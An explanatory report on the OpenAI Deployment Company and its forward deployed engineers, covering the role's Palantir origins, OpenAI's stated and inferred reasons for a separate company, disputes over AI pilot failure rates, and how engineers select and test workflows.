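# Forward deployed engineers as the operating model of the OpenAI Deployment Company

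## What a forward deployed engineer is

On 11 May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, also called DeployCo, which it majority-owns and controls. The company sends software engineers, whom OpenAI calls forward deployed engineers (FDEs), into other organisations to work beside managers, technical staff and the people who do the daily work. According to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2026), their job is to find where AI can make the most difference, redesign the client's infrastructure and most important procedures around it, and turn the gains into lasting systems. A typical engagement starts with a diagnosis of where AI would add value. The engineers and the client's leaders then choose a few procedures to work on, and the engineers design, build, test and install the new systems from inside the organisation.

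An FDE is a software engineer who is employed by a supplier but works inside a client organisation, building systems on the supplier's product. The term "forward deployed" comes from military usage. The role exists because some software does not work out of the box (Rijo, 2026, *Forward-deployed engineer*). The client's data sits in old systems, its procedures are unique, and its security rules stop outside tools from connecting. The FDE writes the code needed to make the product work under these conditions.

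### The example of a loan file

Suppose a small manufacturer asks its bank for a loan. An analyst collects the firm's accounts, tax returns and earlier correspondence, copies figures into a spreadsheet, checks them against the bank's lending rules and writes a memo. A credit officer reads the memo and makes a decision, which a colleague enters in the bank's records. These steps, together with the people and systems that carry them out, are a *workflow*.

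The simplest way to bring AI into it is *model access*. The bank pays for a subscription or by the amount of text the model processes, and builds any tools itself. The analyst can paste the accounts into a chat window and get a summary. This saves some reading, but the analyst still has to fetch the documents, check the summary and retype the figures, and the credit officer's queue is no shorter.

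*Integration* means connecting the model to the document store, customer database, lending rules and approval procedure, so that a draft memo is waiting when the analyst opens the file. Permissions matter as much as data. If the bank bars an analyst from a relative's loan file, the model must not reveal its contents to that analyst.

A *pilot* is a limited trial, before people depend on the system. The bank might have five analysts run it for six weeks on loans it has already decided, and compare the drafts with the memos its staff wrote. A bad draft does almost no harm. In *production*, the whole department uses the system every day on live applications. A misread balance sheet can now lead the bank to make a bad loan, and someone has to be on call when the document store changes its format. OpenAI's *Forward deployed engineers bringing AI to enterprises* defines forward deployed engineering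 as the way the company gets AI into production where permissions, compliance rules and old infrastructure constrain the design from the start.

The loan file example is close to a real case. In The Decoder's interview *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices*, Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, said that the bank BBVA originally wanted to automate the writing of credit documents, a once-a-year task. OpenAI instead proposed a function that reassesses credit risk every week or every day. If this account is accurate, an FDE's job includes challenging what the client asks for. The account comes from the supplier, however, and Fournier put no figure on the benefit.

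### How the job differs from similar ones

Several older jobs are much like forward deployed engineering. Three questions help distinguish them: who writes the code that runs in production, who is responsible for the result, and whether the supplier uses the lessons to improve its product.

| Job | Writes production code? | Answers for the result? | Lessons return to the supplier's product? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
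| Forward deployed engineer | Yes, on the client's systems | Yes, at least to the employer | Yes, by design |
| Solutions architect | Rarely | Mostly for the advice | Sometimes |
| Management consultant | Traditionally no, though many firms now build | Mostly for the advice | Seldom, as the firm does not own the product |
| Contract programmer | Yes | For meeting the client's specification | No |

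OpenAI also employs solutions architects, technical advisers who help clients work out what to build. The clearest difference between them and FDEs is where they write code. Orosz (2025) reports in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* that the architects rarely write code on a client's infrastructure and usually build a proof of concept from anonymised data or an offline extract. FDEs write code directly on the client's infrastructure, using the client's own tools. At the bank, the architect would demonstrate the idea on a batch of anonymised files, while the FDE would have a login to the document store.

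A contract programmer would have that login too, but the client tells the contractor what to build, and the job is done once the code meets the specification, even if nobody needed it. OpenAI's advert for the London post, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, puts FDEs in charge of everything from discovery to rollout, and the measures of success include adoption in production and measurable change in the workflow. The advert for their managers, *Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering*, describes responsibility for technical and business outcomes "end to end". Colin Jarvis, OpenAI's global head of forward deployed engineering, told Ojstersek (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role*, that the value lies in solving the problem, not in the code, and that engineers should ideally make themselves obsolete. If the client needs them again for the same problem, they probably did not solve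 it entirely.

All of this concerns what OpenAI expects of its staff. When a job advert says that an FDE "owns" an outcome, it means the engineer's manager will assess them on it. The contract with the client determines whether OpenAI bears any of the loss if the client's system fails, so an FDE can own an outcome in this sense even when OpenAI bears none of the loss.

Management consultants are hard to distinguish from FDEs because consulting firms also build things. Everest Group's *Palantir* describes them as selling time and expertise and often producing custom solutions. Orosz's contrast between consultants, who make one-off recommendations, and FDEs, who generally stay with a client for the long term, is therefore too simple. A consultancy that built the bank's loan system and stayed to look after it would be writing production code, and might well be responsible for the result. But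 it would not control the model. If the model kept misreading balance sheets, the consultants could work around the fault or report it to the supplier, while an FDE could take it to colleagues who are able to change the model.

Orosz distinguishes FDEs from people with similar titles, such as sales engineer or agent engineer, mainly by this contribution to the supplier's own product. The distinction is less clear at OpenAI, where solutions architects, who advise clients but seldom touch their systems, also contribute to the product. They built a framework called Swarm to help clients run networks of AI agents, and it was the forerunner of the Agents SDK, a toolkit that OpenAI now offers to developers generally. FDEs at OpenAI differ from these advisers mainly in doing hands-on work. Other employers define the role differently. The payments company Ramp expects its FDEs to help close sales,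 and Lindy, which sells software for managing AI agents, treats the role as closer to a technical consultant.

As an example of the daily work, Jarvis told Ojstersek about a client in Japan that is using AI to move old applications to newer technology. Migrating one of these systems can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An FDE might spend one day asking the payments team what matters to them in the migration, and the next day turning their answers into tests. On another day they might write migration code or build a screen that shows the migration's progress. OpenAI tells new FDEs to expect to spend about half their time at the client's site, though the share is around 80% in Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Palantir, where the job began, expects about a quarter.

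### Palantir's Deltas

Palantir is an American data-analysis company, founded in 2003, that works for law-enforcement agencies, armed forces and private businesses. It called its forward deployed engineers "Deltas" and its product engineers "Devs". Devs build each feature once for all customers, while Deltas adapt the whole platform to a single customer. In the company's shorthand, which Rijo repeats, a Dev works on "one capability, many customers" and a Delta on "one customer, many capabilities".

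Palantir needed FDEs partly because its early customers, intelligence and defence agencies, were hard to get access to. Even a demonstration could take weeks of non-disclosure agreements and security clearances, so Palantir would have learned little by shipping software and waiting for comments. Shyam Sankar, now the company's chief technology officer, has written that FDEs make sure the software solves the customers' problem "and not some proxy for their problem".

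The users were another reason. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) quotes Meline von Brentano, a strategy executive at Palantir, who recalls that the company sent engineers from its Palo Alto office to remote places to serve "incredibly skilled but non-technical operators". Orosz suspects that office politics also played a part. Bureaucracy often delays projects in large traditional organisations more than the technology does, and an outsider who has never learned the internal rules may get on with the work anyway. This guess fits the kind of customer Palantir had.

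Until about 2016 Palantir had more FDEs than ordinary software engineers. That year it launched Foundry, a data platform for companies and civilian government, and many Deltas moved back into product engineering to work on it. By Rijo's account, Foundry incorporated much of the custom work they had done for individual customers. This is the best historical case of a supplier building lessons from the field into its product, and it took Palantir more than a decade.

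Sources disagree about when the title originated. Sankar claims to have coined it in 2007, a date that *The Register* reported without verifying. *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dates it to 2011. The term was in use by 27 June 2011, when Kellblog published *Why Palantir makes my head hurt* (2011), whose author was already tired of it. If Palantir introduced the title that year, outsiders started arguing about it within months. An earlier start seems likelier, but no independent evidence supports 2007 in particular.

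Kellblog complained that Palantir's field staff were the same pre-sales and post-sales consultants that other software firms had, under a grander name, but conceded that a company can hire better people by telling them they are engineers. Hollands gives a similar but more admiring account, in which Palantir took its solutions engineers and integration engineers, who tend to rank low in an engineering department, and gave them a title that echoes Delta Force. Hollands calls this "title arbitrage".

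Both are probably right about the title. But the job itself was different, since a new title alone would not have moved a customer's custom code into Foundry. The warning is still useful, because some of the many companies now advertising for FDEs will have changed little besides the title. US-style "forward-deployed" postings were more than 1,000% higher in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to figures from the labour-market data firm Lightcast, cited by Fore.

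### OpenAI's own team

OpenAI adopted the role in early 2025. Jarvis had joined the company as a solutions architect in 2022 and went on to run that group. Orosz reports that Jarvis presented a business case for a separate FDE team at the beginning of 2025, and that the team started with two engineers. In *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advert for a post in Paris that was online by May 2025, OpenAI invited applicants to become "founding FDEs" and said that demand for hands-on technical help had grown over the previous year.

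By August 2025 the team had more than ten engineers. The figures for later that year, 39 and then 52, fit the trend but are less well sourced than the earlier and later ones. In August 2026 Ojstersek put the number at about 140. That figure covers everyone in the FDE organisation, which may include people who are not engineers, so it is not quite comparable with the starting figure of two.

One press account says Fournier has led OpenAI's FDEs for four years, which would put the team's start in 2022, but the evidence for a start in early 2025, with Jarvis as head, is much stronger. In November 2024, Sifted's *‘I don’t see Mistral as competition’* (2024) described Fournier as a solutions architect who had just returned from New York to lead the Paris office. The Decoder's interview from mid-2026 says Fournier co-founded the FDE team "two years ago" and was its first FDE. Even two years seems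 too long, unless it includes similar work from before the team formally existed. Artefact's *Arnaud Fournier*, a conference speaker page, lists Fournier as head of FDE for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which is only part of the team, and mentions earlier leadership roles at Palantir. The four years may include some of that time, but this is a guess.

OpenAI has two groups of FDEs, one internal and one in the Deployment Company. The internal team sits between OpenAI's sales side and its product and research groups. Jarvis told Ojstersek that OpenAI plans to keep this team fairly small and focused on gathering insights for product and research. The Deployment Company, which recruits partly by buying other firms, had about 200 people by August 2026, and OpenAI wants it to keep growing. Ojstersek describes its purpose as entirely to solve customers' problems. The company's recruiting has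 a similar emphasis. *Forward Deployed Engineer* (OpenAI Deployment Company, 2026) places the business at the intersection of advanced AI, enterprise transformation and "scaled services delivery".

The definition of an FDE fits OpenAI's internal team fairly well. It is less clear whether the Deployment Company's engineers will meet the requirement that lessons from their work feed back into the product. OpenAI promises that the new company will operate as an extension of OpenAI and keep clients close to OpenAI's research and product teams. If that connection is weak, the Deployment Company's FDEs would still write production code and be responsible for results, but that would not distinguish them from engineers at a good consulting firm.

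## Why OpenAI set up a separate company

OpenAI could have gone on enlarging the FDE team it already had. Instead it set up a second organisation, with outside shareholders, to do much the same work. In the launch announcement of 11 May 2026, OpenAI gave its reasons over a few paragraphs. Put as an argument, they run like this:

- Models are now capable enough for businesses to apply them to larger and more important parts of their work.
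- What limits businesses now is how well they can deploy the models.
- Deployment needs its own "operating model, pace, and customer focus".
- Therefore a standalone unit should do it.

OpenAI says effective deployment will define "the next stage of enterprise AI". Emergence Capital, an investor in the new company, writes more bluntly in *The Deployment Era Is Here* (2026) that "the bottleneck has moved from capability to deployment".

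### From the first reports to the launch

OpenAI had been talking about a deployment gap since the start of the year. In January, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that the idea of a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can already do and the value organisations get from it, had kept coming up at the World Economic Forum in Davos (Fortune, 2026). In February, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for running AI agents inside companies, and the Frontier Alliances, a programme that pairs its forward deployed engineers with consultants from BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini.

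On 16 March, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026) cited four people who said OpenAI was in advanced talks with the private equity firms TPG, Advent International, Bain Capital and Brookfield. The proposed joint venture would distribute OpenAI's products across the businesses those firms own, and beyond. The investors would put in about $4 billion, a figure Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) also reported that day. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told Reuters that the company was "building a deployment arm" to work directly with enterprises and partners. The next day, Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026) cited a source who expected a subsidiary majority-owned by OpenAI and staffed by FDEs, with the private equity firms as minority investors and first customers.

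In April, Brad Lightcap gave up the post of chief operating officer to lead special projects, mainly the private equity venture, according to a memo described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). Fournier became the new company's chief technology officer the same month. On 8 April OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser (2026), repeated Friar's phrase about overhang in *The next phase of enterprise AI* and wrote that OpenAI was "also a deployment company". The internal name DeployCo became public on 22 April, when Quartz (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report on the venture. In early May, a week before the launch, OpenAI confirmed that it had finalised the deal with 19 investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet*. OpenAI publicly announced the company on 11 May, along with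 an agreement to buy Tomoro, a British AI consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

So the lead investors, the approximate sums, the majority ownership and the use of FDEs were under discussion by mid-March, two months before OpenAI published its argument. Friar was already making part of that argument in January, so it wasn't an afterthought. But Simo's statement and Dresser's note explain only why OpenAI wanted to do more deployment, not why a separate company should do it.

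### Larger parts of a business's work

Few people in this debate deny that models can now take on bigger pieces of work. Jarvis described an example from OpenAI's engineers to Md Nur in *Double-clicking on why forward deployed engineers will be key for agentic AI*. FDEs working inside a global semiconductor design company found 23 uses for AI in its design process, and the time needed for one complicated workflow fell from six weeks to a day. Jarvis did not name the company, and because this was the best of the 23 cases, it is weak evidence of how well the other 22 worked.

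The BBVA credit-risk tool is a more useful example because a client has also spoken about it. The account comes from 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2026. Fran Martínez López, who leads risk transformation at the bank, said that the team had worked on the tool alone for months before an OpenAI engineer showed them a different way to build it. The new design included AI agents that checked other agents' output. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

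If the engineer's design produced that gain, it is good evidence for OpenAI's case that the capability was there and the bank lacked the skill to use it. But Fournier told The Decoder that the BBVA system also improved sharply between GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.5, so some of the gain may have come from better models. Neither account separates the two effects. The difference matters to a client deciding whether to pay for engineers, because a client that waits may get the benefit of a better model without them. Models can do larger parts of the work, but their weaknesses are still a limit. At 80% accuracy, however the bank measures it, staff still have a good deal to check.

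### Do corporate AI projects stall?

OpenAI based its claim that deployment holds businesses back on its own experience. It wrote that more than a million businesses had adopted its products and that "one pattern" had become clear across them, but it gave no figures for how many had got stuck. Lightcap's launch statement, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield*, was no more precise: "Our customers tell us they need help going from pilot to production." A month earlier, Dresser had written that companies were "past the experimentation phase". Both statements can be true of different companies, but OpenAI would need figures to show which situation is more common.

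Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's Project NANDA, became famous for finding that 95% of corporate pilots of generative AI had shown no measurable return. Between January and June 2025, they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences. They called the findings preliminary, but Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, described how the news drove down the shares of many technology companies.

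It is hard to establish what the 95% is a percentage of. *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2025) quotes the MIT report as saying that 5% of integrated pilots "are extracting millions in value", but restates this as 95% of *businesses* getting no measurable return. Fortune (2025), whose article did much to spread the claim, wrote that about 5% of pilot programmes achieve "rapid revenue acceleration", and gave a different sample, of 150 interviews and 350 employees.

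A set of figures in Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, a summary of the report, suggests yet another meaning. For AI systems built for a company's own processes, 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had one in production. On those figures the 5% is a share of all the organisations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four reached production:

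5% ÷ 20% = 25%

For general tools such as ChatGPT, more than 80% had run a pilot and about 40% had deployed one, so roughly half of those that ran a pilot went on to deploy. By this count, custom systems get stuck more often than chat tools, which supports OpenAI's case. But a 75% failure rate is well below 95%, and "failure" is too strong a word for projects that had not finished.

*Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (Penn, 2025) pointed out that the study covered only six months. Fournier has said that much of what is now going into production began six to twelve months ago, so a healthy project could have counted as stuck. BigDATAwire also objected to the study's definition of success, under which a pilot that brought some benefit but no sustained gain in profit was a failure.

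Others doubted that the data supported the headline. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticized the study for giving the 95% figure in a single sentence, without explaining how it was calculated and with little information about who took part. The Wharton professor Kevin Werbach raised the same objection, which was still unanswered when LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025) raised it again that November. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours called the study "incredibly weak". The researchers may also have had an interest in the result, because they blamed the failures largely on tools that do not learn or adapt to a company's work, and Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents that can learn, according to Virtualization Review (2025).

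The same report also found that projects done with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for projects that companies built alone. This is weak evidence for OpenAI's plan, because it rests on the same small sample and companies may well give outsiders the projects that already have a budget and a sponsor. It also gives no reason to prefer the firm that makes the model over a consultancy, since a consultancy counts as an outside partner too.

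Larger surveys show less dramatic results. Deloitte's 2026 survey on the state of AI, with 3,235 responses, found that only a quarter of organisations had at least 40% of their pilots in production. McKinsey's 2025 survey, which Emergence Capital cites, found that 88% of organisations use AI in at least one function but fewer than 40% have scaled it beyond a pilot. Both firms have a commercial interest, since Deloitte sells help with AI projects and McKinsey is an investor in the Deployment Company, as is Emergence Capital. Still, both results are consistent with the stronger parts of the MIT report, and neither relies on a failure rate near 95%.

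Wharton researchers reported in October 2025 that about 75% of enterprises already saw a positive return from generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares this result with the MIT figure. The two can both be true, because a company can have a positive return on a cheap chat subscription while its one ambitious custom system remains unfinished.

Most organisations probably have far more AI in trials than in daily use, but the number of pilots does not explain why. Some pilots should end. If five analysts at the bank try a drafting tool for six weeks and find it useless, the trial has served its purpose. Jarvis attributes the problem to companies spreading their effort over many minor uses and rebuilding data access, testing and security for each one. He told Md Nur that better models matter, but that without the right technical staff and organisation "the value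 stays trapped in pilots". Yet the success he cited was Morgan Stanley's internal assistant, which more than 98% of its adviser teams use, and he credited Morgan Stanley's own investment in testing, controls and the advisers' trust. His example is evidence that deployment skill matters and that a client can have it.

### Whether deployment needs its own company

OpenAI said in May that deployment requires a distinct operating model, pace and customer focus, but did not elaborate. Jarvis explained more in August, telling Ojstersek that the internal FDE team had worked with different clients for some time and noticed that the clients kept bringing the same problems. He said this was one reason for starting the Deployment Company. The work is therefore split between a small internal team that learns and a growing company that serves clients.

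A division of labour could resolve a conflict between research and client services. A team that exists to learn gains much more from its first bank client than from its tenth, but a services business prefers the tenth because its engineers can reuse what they built for the first nine. If one manager had to serve both aims with the same people, work for paying clients would probably crowd out the research. OpenAI has staffed its internal organisation accordingly. Its advert for a platform engineer there describes a group that works alongside the client teams and turns what they build into reusable parts.

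This is a good reason to have two teams, but OpenAI could have given a second department its own managers, hiring targets and way of working without setting up a separate company.

The two groups' roles also overlap more than Jarvis's account suggests. In an advert for an FDE post in Seoul, OpenAI describes its internal engineers as leading deployments for its "most strategic customers", which goes well beyond gathering lessons. On its web page about the Deployment Company, OpenAI describes a cycle of "build, prove, generalize" in which client work turns into product features, the purpose Jarvis gave to the internal team. As of July, according to 赵, OpenAI was temporarily lending internal FDEs to the Deployment Company to help it grow. The new company was then still choosing its first clients and giving priority to those with a long relationship with OpenAI.

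All this fits the announcement's description of the Deployment Company as "an extension of OpenAI" better than its description of it as "a standalone business unit". Independence is supposed to provide focus and speed. Closeness to OpenAI is supposed to let engineers build for models that it has not yet released, and to give clients a "unified experience" whichever company they deal with. These aims are compatible when they concern hiring and information, but harder to reconcile when they concern advice. An engineer focused only on the customer would sometimes recommend a rival's model, or a cheaper solution that relies less on any model, and an extension of OpenAI has little reason to want that.

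Software suppliers have tried a separate deployment company before. Axios gave the example of Avanade, which Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture formed in 2000 to install Microsoft's products in large enterprises. Accenture eventually took a controlling stake and Microsoft kept a minority. Microsoft evidently did not need to control the company that installed its software to keep selling it. OpenAI, by contrast, controls its deployment company, and the consulting firms Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey are among the minority investors.

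The Deployment Company also does not replace OpenAI's work through consultancies. When The Decoder asked why OpenAI needs its own engineers, Fournier said that the people who create the technology have to be "deeply embedded" with customers to bring it to them well, and that consultants find it hard to keep up. But the interviewer did not get a clear account of how OpenAI's engineers and the consultants divide the work. In July OpenAI put $150 million into a new partner network that includes BCG, Bain and Accenture. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said OpenAI might need the consultancies because AI laboratories are strong on the technology but lack the consultancies' access to boards and senior executives. OpenAI replied that it often discusses AI strategy with boards.

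Neither Fournier nor Jarvis has withdrawn any of the reasons given in May. Fournier restated the main one in July, saying that the gap between what models can do and what people use them for had never been so wide. The explanation about repeated problems and a small team for learning was added over the summer. OpenAI returned to the subject on 22 October with a post titled *What forward deployed engineering means at OpenAI*, listed on its *AI Adoption* news page.

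### Reasons that observers infer

Journalists and investors have proposed several other motives, most of which OpenAI has not stated. They most often mention competition with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Next Web called the launch "part response to Anthropic", on the grounds that large contracts had been shifting to Anthropic for a year and that eight of the ten largest American companies were Claude customers. Reuters also described Anthropic as ahead among corporate clients. Anthropic was negotiating a similar venture with other private equity firms that spring, which is consistent with this motive but does not show which company was following the other. Axios wrote in March that Anthropic's talks had begun several months earlier, while OpenAI's FDE team dates from early 2025.

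A related theory is that OpenAI set up the company because AI models are becoming harder to tell apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* presents the company as OpenAI's answer to that problem, because a competitor with an equally good model can't easily replace OpenAI once a client has rebuilt its main processes around OpenAI's models and tools. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026), a report on the company's second acquisition, contains similar reasoning. OpenAI would be unlikely to include this motive in an announcement addressed to those clients. The theory is plausible, but it explains why OpenAI wants engineers inside client organisations, not why it needed a separate company, since its internal team could also provide them.

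The same is true of a coming sale of shares to the public. Three people told Reuters in March that the race for private equity partners was growing more urgent because both OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to list as early as that year. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, also linked the two in August, describing engineers sent into enterprises ahead of the share sales. Business customers matter to the planned listing. Dresser said in April that they accounted for more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and she expected them to equal consumers by the end of 2026. The Next Web added that a deployment business lets investors measure customers won and orders booked, where before they had only a forecast. This is The Next Web's interpretation, which no one at OpenAI has confirmed.

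OpenAI has only partly stated one of its motives, which is access to the investors' portfolio companies. It said in the announcement that its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Axios explained that going through a private equity firm is much faster than approaching each of its companies in turn. There is little evidence for The Next Web's description of those companies as a "captive" customer base. Reuters' sources spoke of the investors' influence over how their companies use OpenAI's technology. According to TechInformed, Bain & Company promised its private equity clients priority access to joint projects, which companies can still decline. The Deployment Company also looked to OpenAI's existing customers first when choosing its initial clients.

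The need for outside capital best explains why OpenAI chose this legal form, since outsiders can't buy shares in a department. By creating a company, OpenAI could keep control while raising more than $4 billion for hiring and acquisitions, on terms written for this business, from investors who specifically wanted a stake in it. It could also bring in consultancies as investors. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) suggests either that the consultancies wanted a closer view of OpenAI's plans to share with clients or that OpenAI had persuaded them to help pay for their own replacement.

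The investors' money pays for engineers whom OpenAI would otherwise have had to fund itself, but their salaries should still appear in OpenAI's consolidated accounts. A parent normally has to include the revenue and costs of a subsidiary it controls, even when other shareholders bear part of the loss. The Next Web's suggestion of a further benefit, that OpenAI could build a large delivery organisation without absorbing the cost on its own income statement, is therefore doubtful.

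## How the engineers choose which work to apply AI to

An engagement starts with what OpenAI calls a "focused diagnostic" to choose a few workflows to rebuild. OpenAI's announcement gives no length, price or template for this stage. Colin Jarvis has described it in more detail, though he was speaking about the internal FDE team he runs. The Deployment Company has borrowed engineers from that team, so its methods are probably similar.

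### The diagnostic

Jarvis told Md Nur that an engagement usually starts with a business problem, not a model. The engineers ask leaders and users which decisions are slow, what information is hard to get, which work is repetitive, and where quality or risk matters most. The answers can conflict. At the bank in the loan-file example, the head of lending might say that approvals take too long, while the analysts say they spend their mornings chasing missing tax returns, which a tool that drafts memos would not help with.

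The engineers also watch people work. *Forward Deployed Engineering for Enterprise LLM Deployments* (2025), a summary of an interview with Jarvis by the machine-learning toolmaker ZenML, describes FDEs spending weeks on site at a European semiconductor company before choosing to work on chip verification. They chose it because the client's engineers spent 70–80% of their time there fixing bugs and maintaining compatibility. Figures like this can be used to estimate how much a problem costs. If a bank employs 200 credit analysts at $150,000 a year each, and they spend 40% of their time gathering documents, that step costs $12 million a year, which is the most the bank could save in salaries by automating it.

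Jarvis told Ojstersek that OpenAI also combines engineers who know the client's industry with others who don't, because outsiders are more likely to challenge the way things have always been done. An engineer who used to work at a bank, for example, will understand the lending rules faster but may take for granted that a credit review happens once a year.

OpenAI says the client's leaders and operating teams help choose the work, but it does not say who decides if an executive and the engineers want different workflows. Either side can in effect refuse, because the client controls access to its data and OpenAI can send its engineers elsewhere. For companies that run their own AI projects, OpenAI's *From experiments to deployments* (2025) recommends that business and technical experts together score ideas on impact, effort, risk and potential for reuse. It also recommends that they check that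 the data is accessible, that test data exists, and that the task suits a language model.

The diagnostic should produce a short list of workflows and a starting point that is valuable and feasible. Jarvis told Md Nur that his team works to broad acceptance criteria based on outcomes, which lets the engineers change the design if it fails or users dislike it. For the bank, one such criterion might be that customers get a loan decision in three days instead of ten. The engineers could meet a specification such as "a drafting tool with a search box" without making any loan faster.

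### Jarvis's selection rules

Jarvis looks for problems in the core of the client's business. His usual example is Morgan Stanley, where OpenAI worked on wealth management, one of the bank's main businesses. According to ZenML, choosing core problems keeps the client committed, makes the effect easier to measure, and forces the engineers to meet high standards of reliability from the start.

The problem should also be worth tens of millions to low billions of dollars in revenue or savings. ZenML does not say whether these are yearly figures. The threshold makes sense given what the engineers cost. According to 赵, Jarvis has said that a team usually has one to five FDEs and stays for months or years. At an assumed $600,000 per engineer per year, a team of five costs $3 million a year. Saving $30 million a year would easily justify that, but saving $1 million would not.

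The Deployment Company may not be able to keep to this threshold. OpenAI says its partners sponsor or work with organisations of many sizes, and a business with $50 million in revenue is unlikely to have a $20 million problem that software can solve. The Deployment Company would have to pass over the smaller organisations, accept less valuable work, or sell much the same system to several of them.

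Someone senior also has to want the result. Jarvis prefers a few problems that "matter enough for leadership to back and for users to care about". Leadership backing matters partly because an FDE may wait months for access to a customer database unless an executive tells the database's owner to grant it.

OpenAI gives somewhat different advice to companies working without its engineers. Its guide suggests starting small, perhaps with a simple agent and data that is not very sensitive. It sorts ideas by value and effort, and leaves those low in both for staff to build themselves. FDEs are suited to ideas high in both. The two approaches are compatible, but a client that follows Jarvis's rules takes on more risk at the beginning, because mistakes in a core function do more damage.

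The rules also make OpenAI's record harder to interpret. A client with a valuable problem, a determined executive and clear measures of success is more likely than most to succeed, whoever builds the system. If FDEs mainly take such clients, a high success rate is partly due to their choice of clients.

Before any diagnostic begins, OpenAI's internal team also considers whether the work will teach OpenAI something. ZenML, in a second summary of the same interview, describes two kinds of engagement. In one, OpenAI already has a product in mind and wants the right client to develop it with. In the other, the client's industry has technical problems, such as chip design, that OpenAI's researchers would like models to handle better. The team turns down well-paid work that serves neither purpose. The Deployment Company exists to serve clients, so it has less reason to be this selective.

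### Generalising too early

Jarvis says the team's biggest mistake was to generalise too early. According to ZenML, OpenAI noticed ChatGPT features that looked useful to many businesses, then looked for problems they could solve. These efforts typically failed. But almost every engagement in which the engineers went "super deep on the customer's problem" produced something other clients could use, even when that wasn't the goal.

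The credit analyst's problem was missing tax returns. An engineer who had spent a week with the analysts would have built a tool that checks each file for missing documents and writes to the applicant. Suppose OpenAI had instead built a summariser for banks because people liked using ChatGPT to summarise long documents. The market would look large, since every bank has long documents, but the summariser wouldn't help the analyst get the missing returns. Other lenders probably have trouble with missing documents too, so the narrower tool might sell better than a summariser.

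In 2023, the payments company Klarna needed instructions covering more than 400 policies for a customer-service model, far too many to write by hand. Jarvis worked out a way to fill in the parts that varied between policies, and this method later became the basis of Swarm.

ZenML's summaries contain no named examples of failed projects, and "almost every" is the team leader's estimate, so it is hard to know how strong the pattern is. Engineers who spend months on a problem are also likely to find something reusable in it, even if no other client ever asks for it. Still, the mechanism is believable, because engineers who generalise early have to guess what clients have in common before seeing how any of them works.

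OpenAI promises that FDEs build custom systems "instead of starting with a generalized product". The Deployment Company will find this harder than the internal team did, because it gains more from reusing earlier work. Engineers who have worked with nine banks will have a strong incentive to decide that the tenth has the same problem. Often it will, but they still have to use the diagnostic to find where this bank differs, a step they could easily skip when in a hurry.

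### The ten-attempt test

Before building anything elaborate, Jarvis likes to check whether a model can do the task at all. He tries about ten examples in the OpenAI Playground, a web page for sending instructions directly to a model. He once gave the model screenshots of web pages to see whether it could operate a browser. If seven or eight attempts succeed, success in production is "plausible" according to ZenML's first summary, while the use "likely works in production" according to its second. The summaries also give different years for the start of the FDE team, so Jarvis may not have used either phrase.

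The statistics support "plausible" at most. Suppose the model succeeds on any one attempt with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of exactly k successes in ten is then

P(k) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. The engineer sees k and wants to know p. An exact 95% interval gives the range of values of p that are reasonably compatible with the result. For seven successes, the lower end is the value of p at which seven or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which seven or fewer would.

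| Result | Observed success rate | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

A model that succeeds in seven out of ten trials might fail on most real cases or on only one in fourteen. A model that is right half the time will score seven or more in 17% of such tests. These lucky scores matter more when the engineers have many ideas to try. If they tested 23 tasks, and the model was right only half the time on each, it would score seven or more on about four of them by luck.

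Even these intervals are too optimistic, because they assume that the ten examples are a random sample of the real work. An engineer who picks examples by hand will tend to pick tidy ones. The Playground also tests only the model, without the client's access permissions, old databases or badly scanned documents.

The test can also reject good ideas. BBVA's credit-risk tool was less than 60% accurate before an OpenAI engineer helped redesign it. If that figure is comparable to a success rate per attempt, a tool at 60% would score below seven in about 62% of tests. The engineer might then have dropped a project that later reached 80% accuracy.

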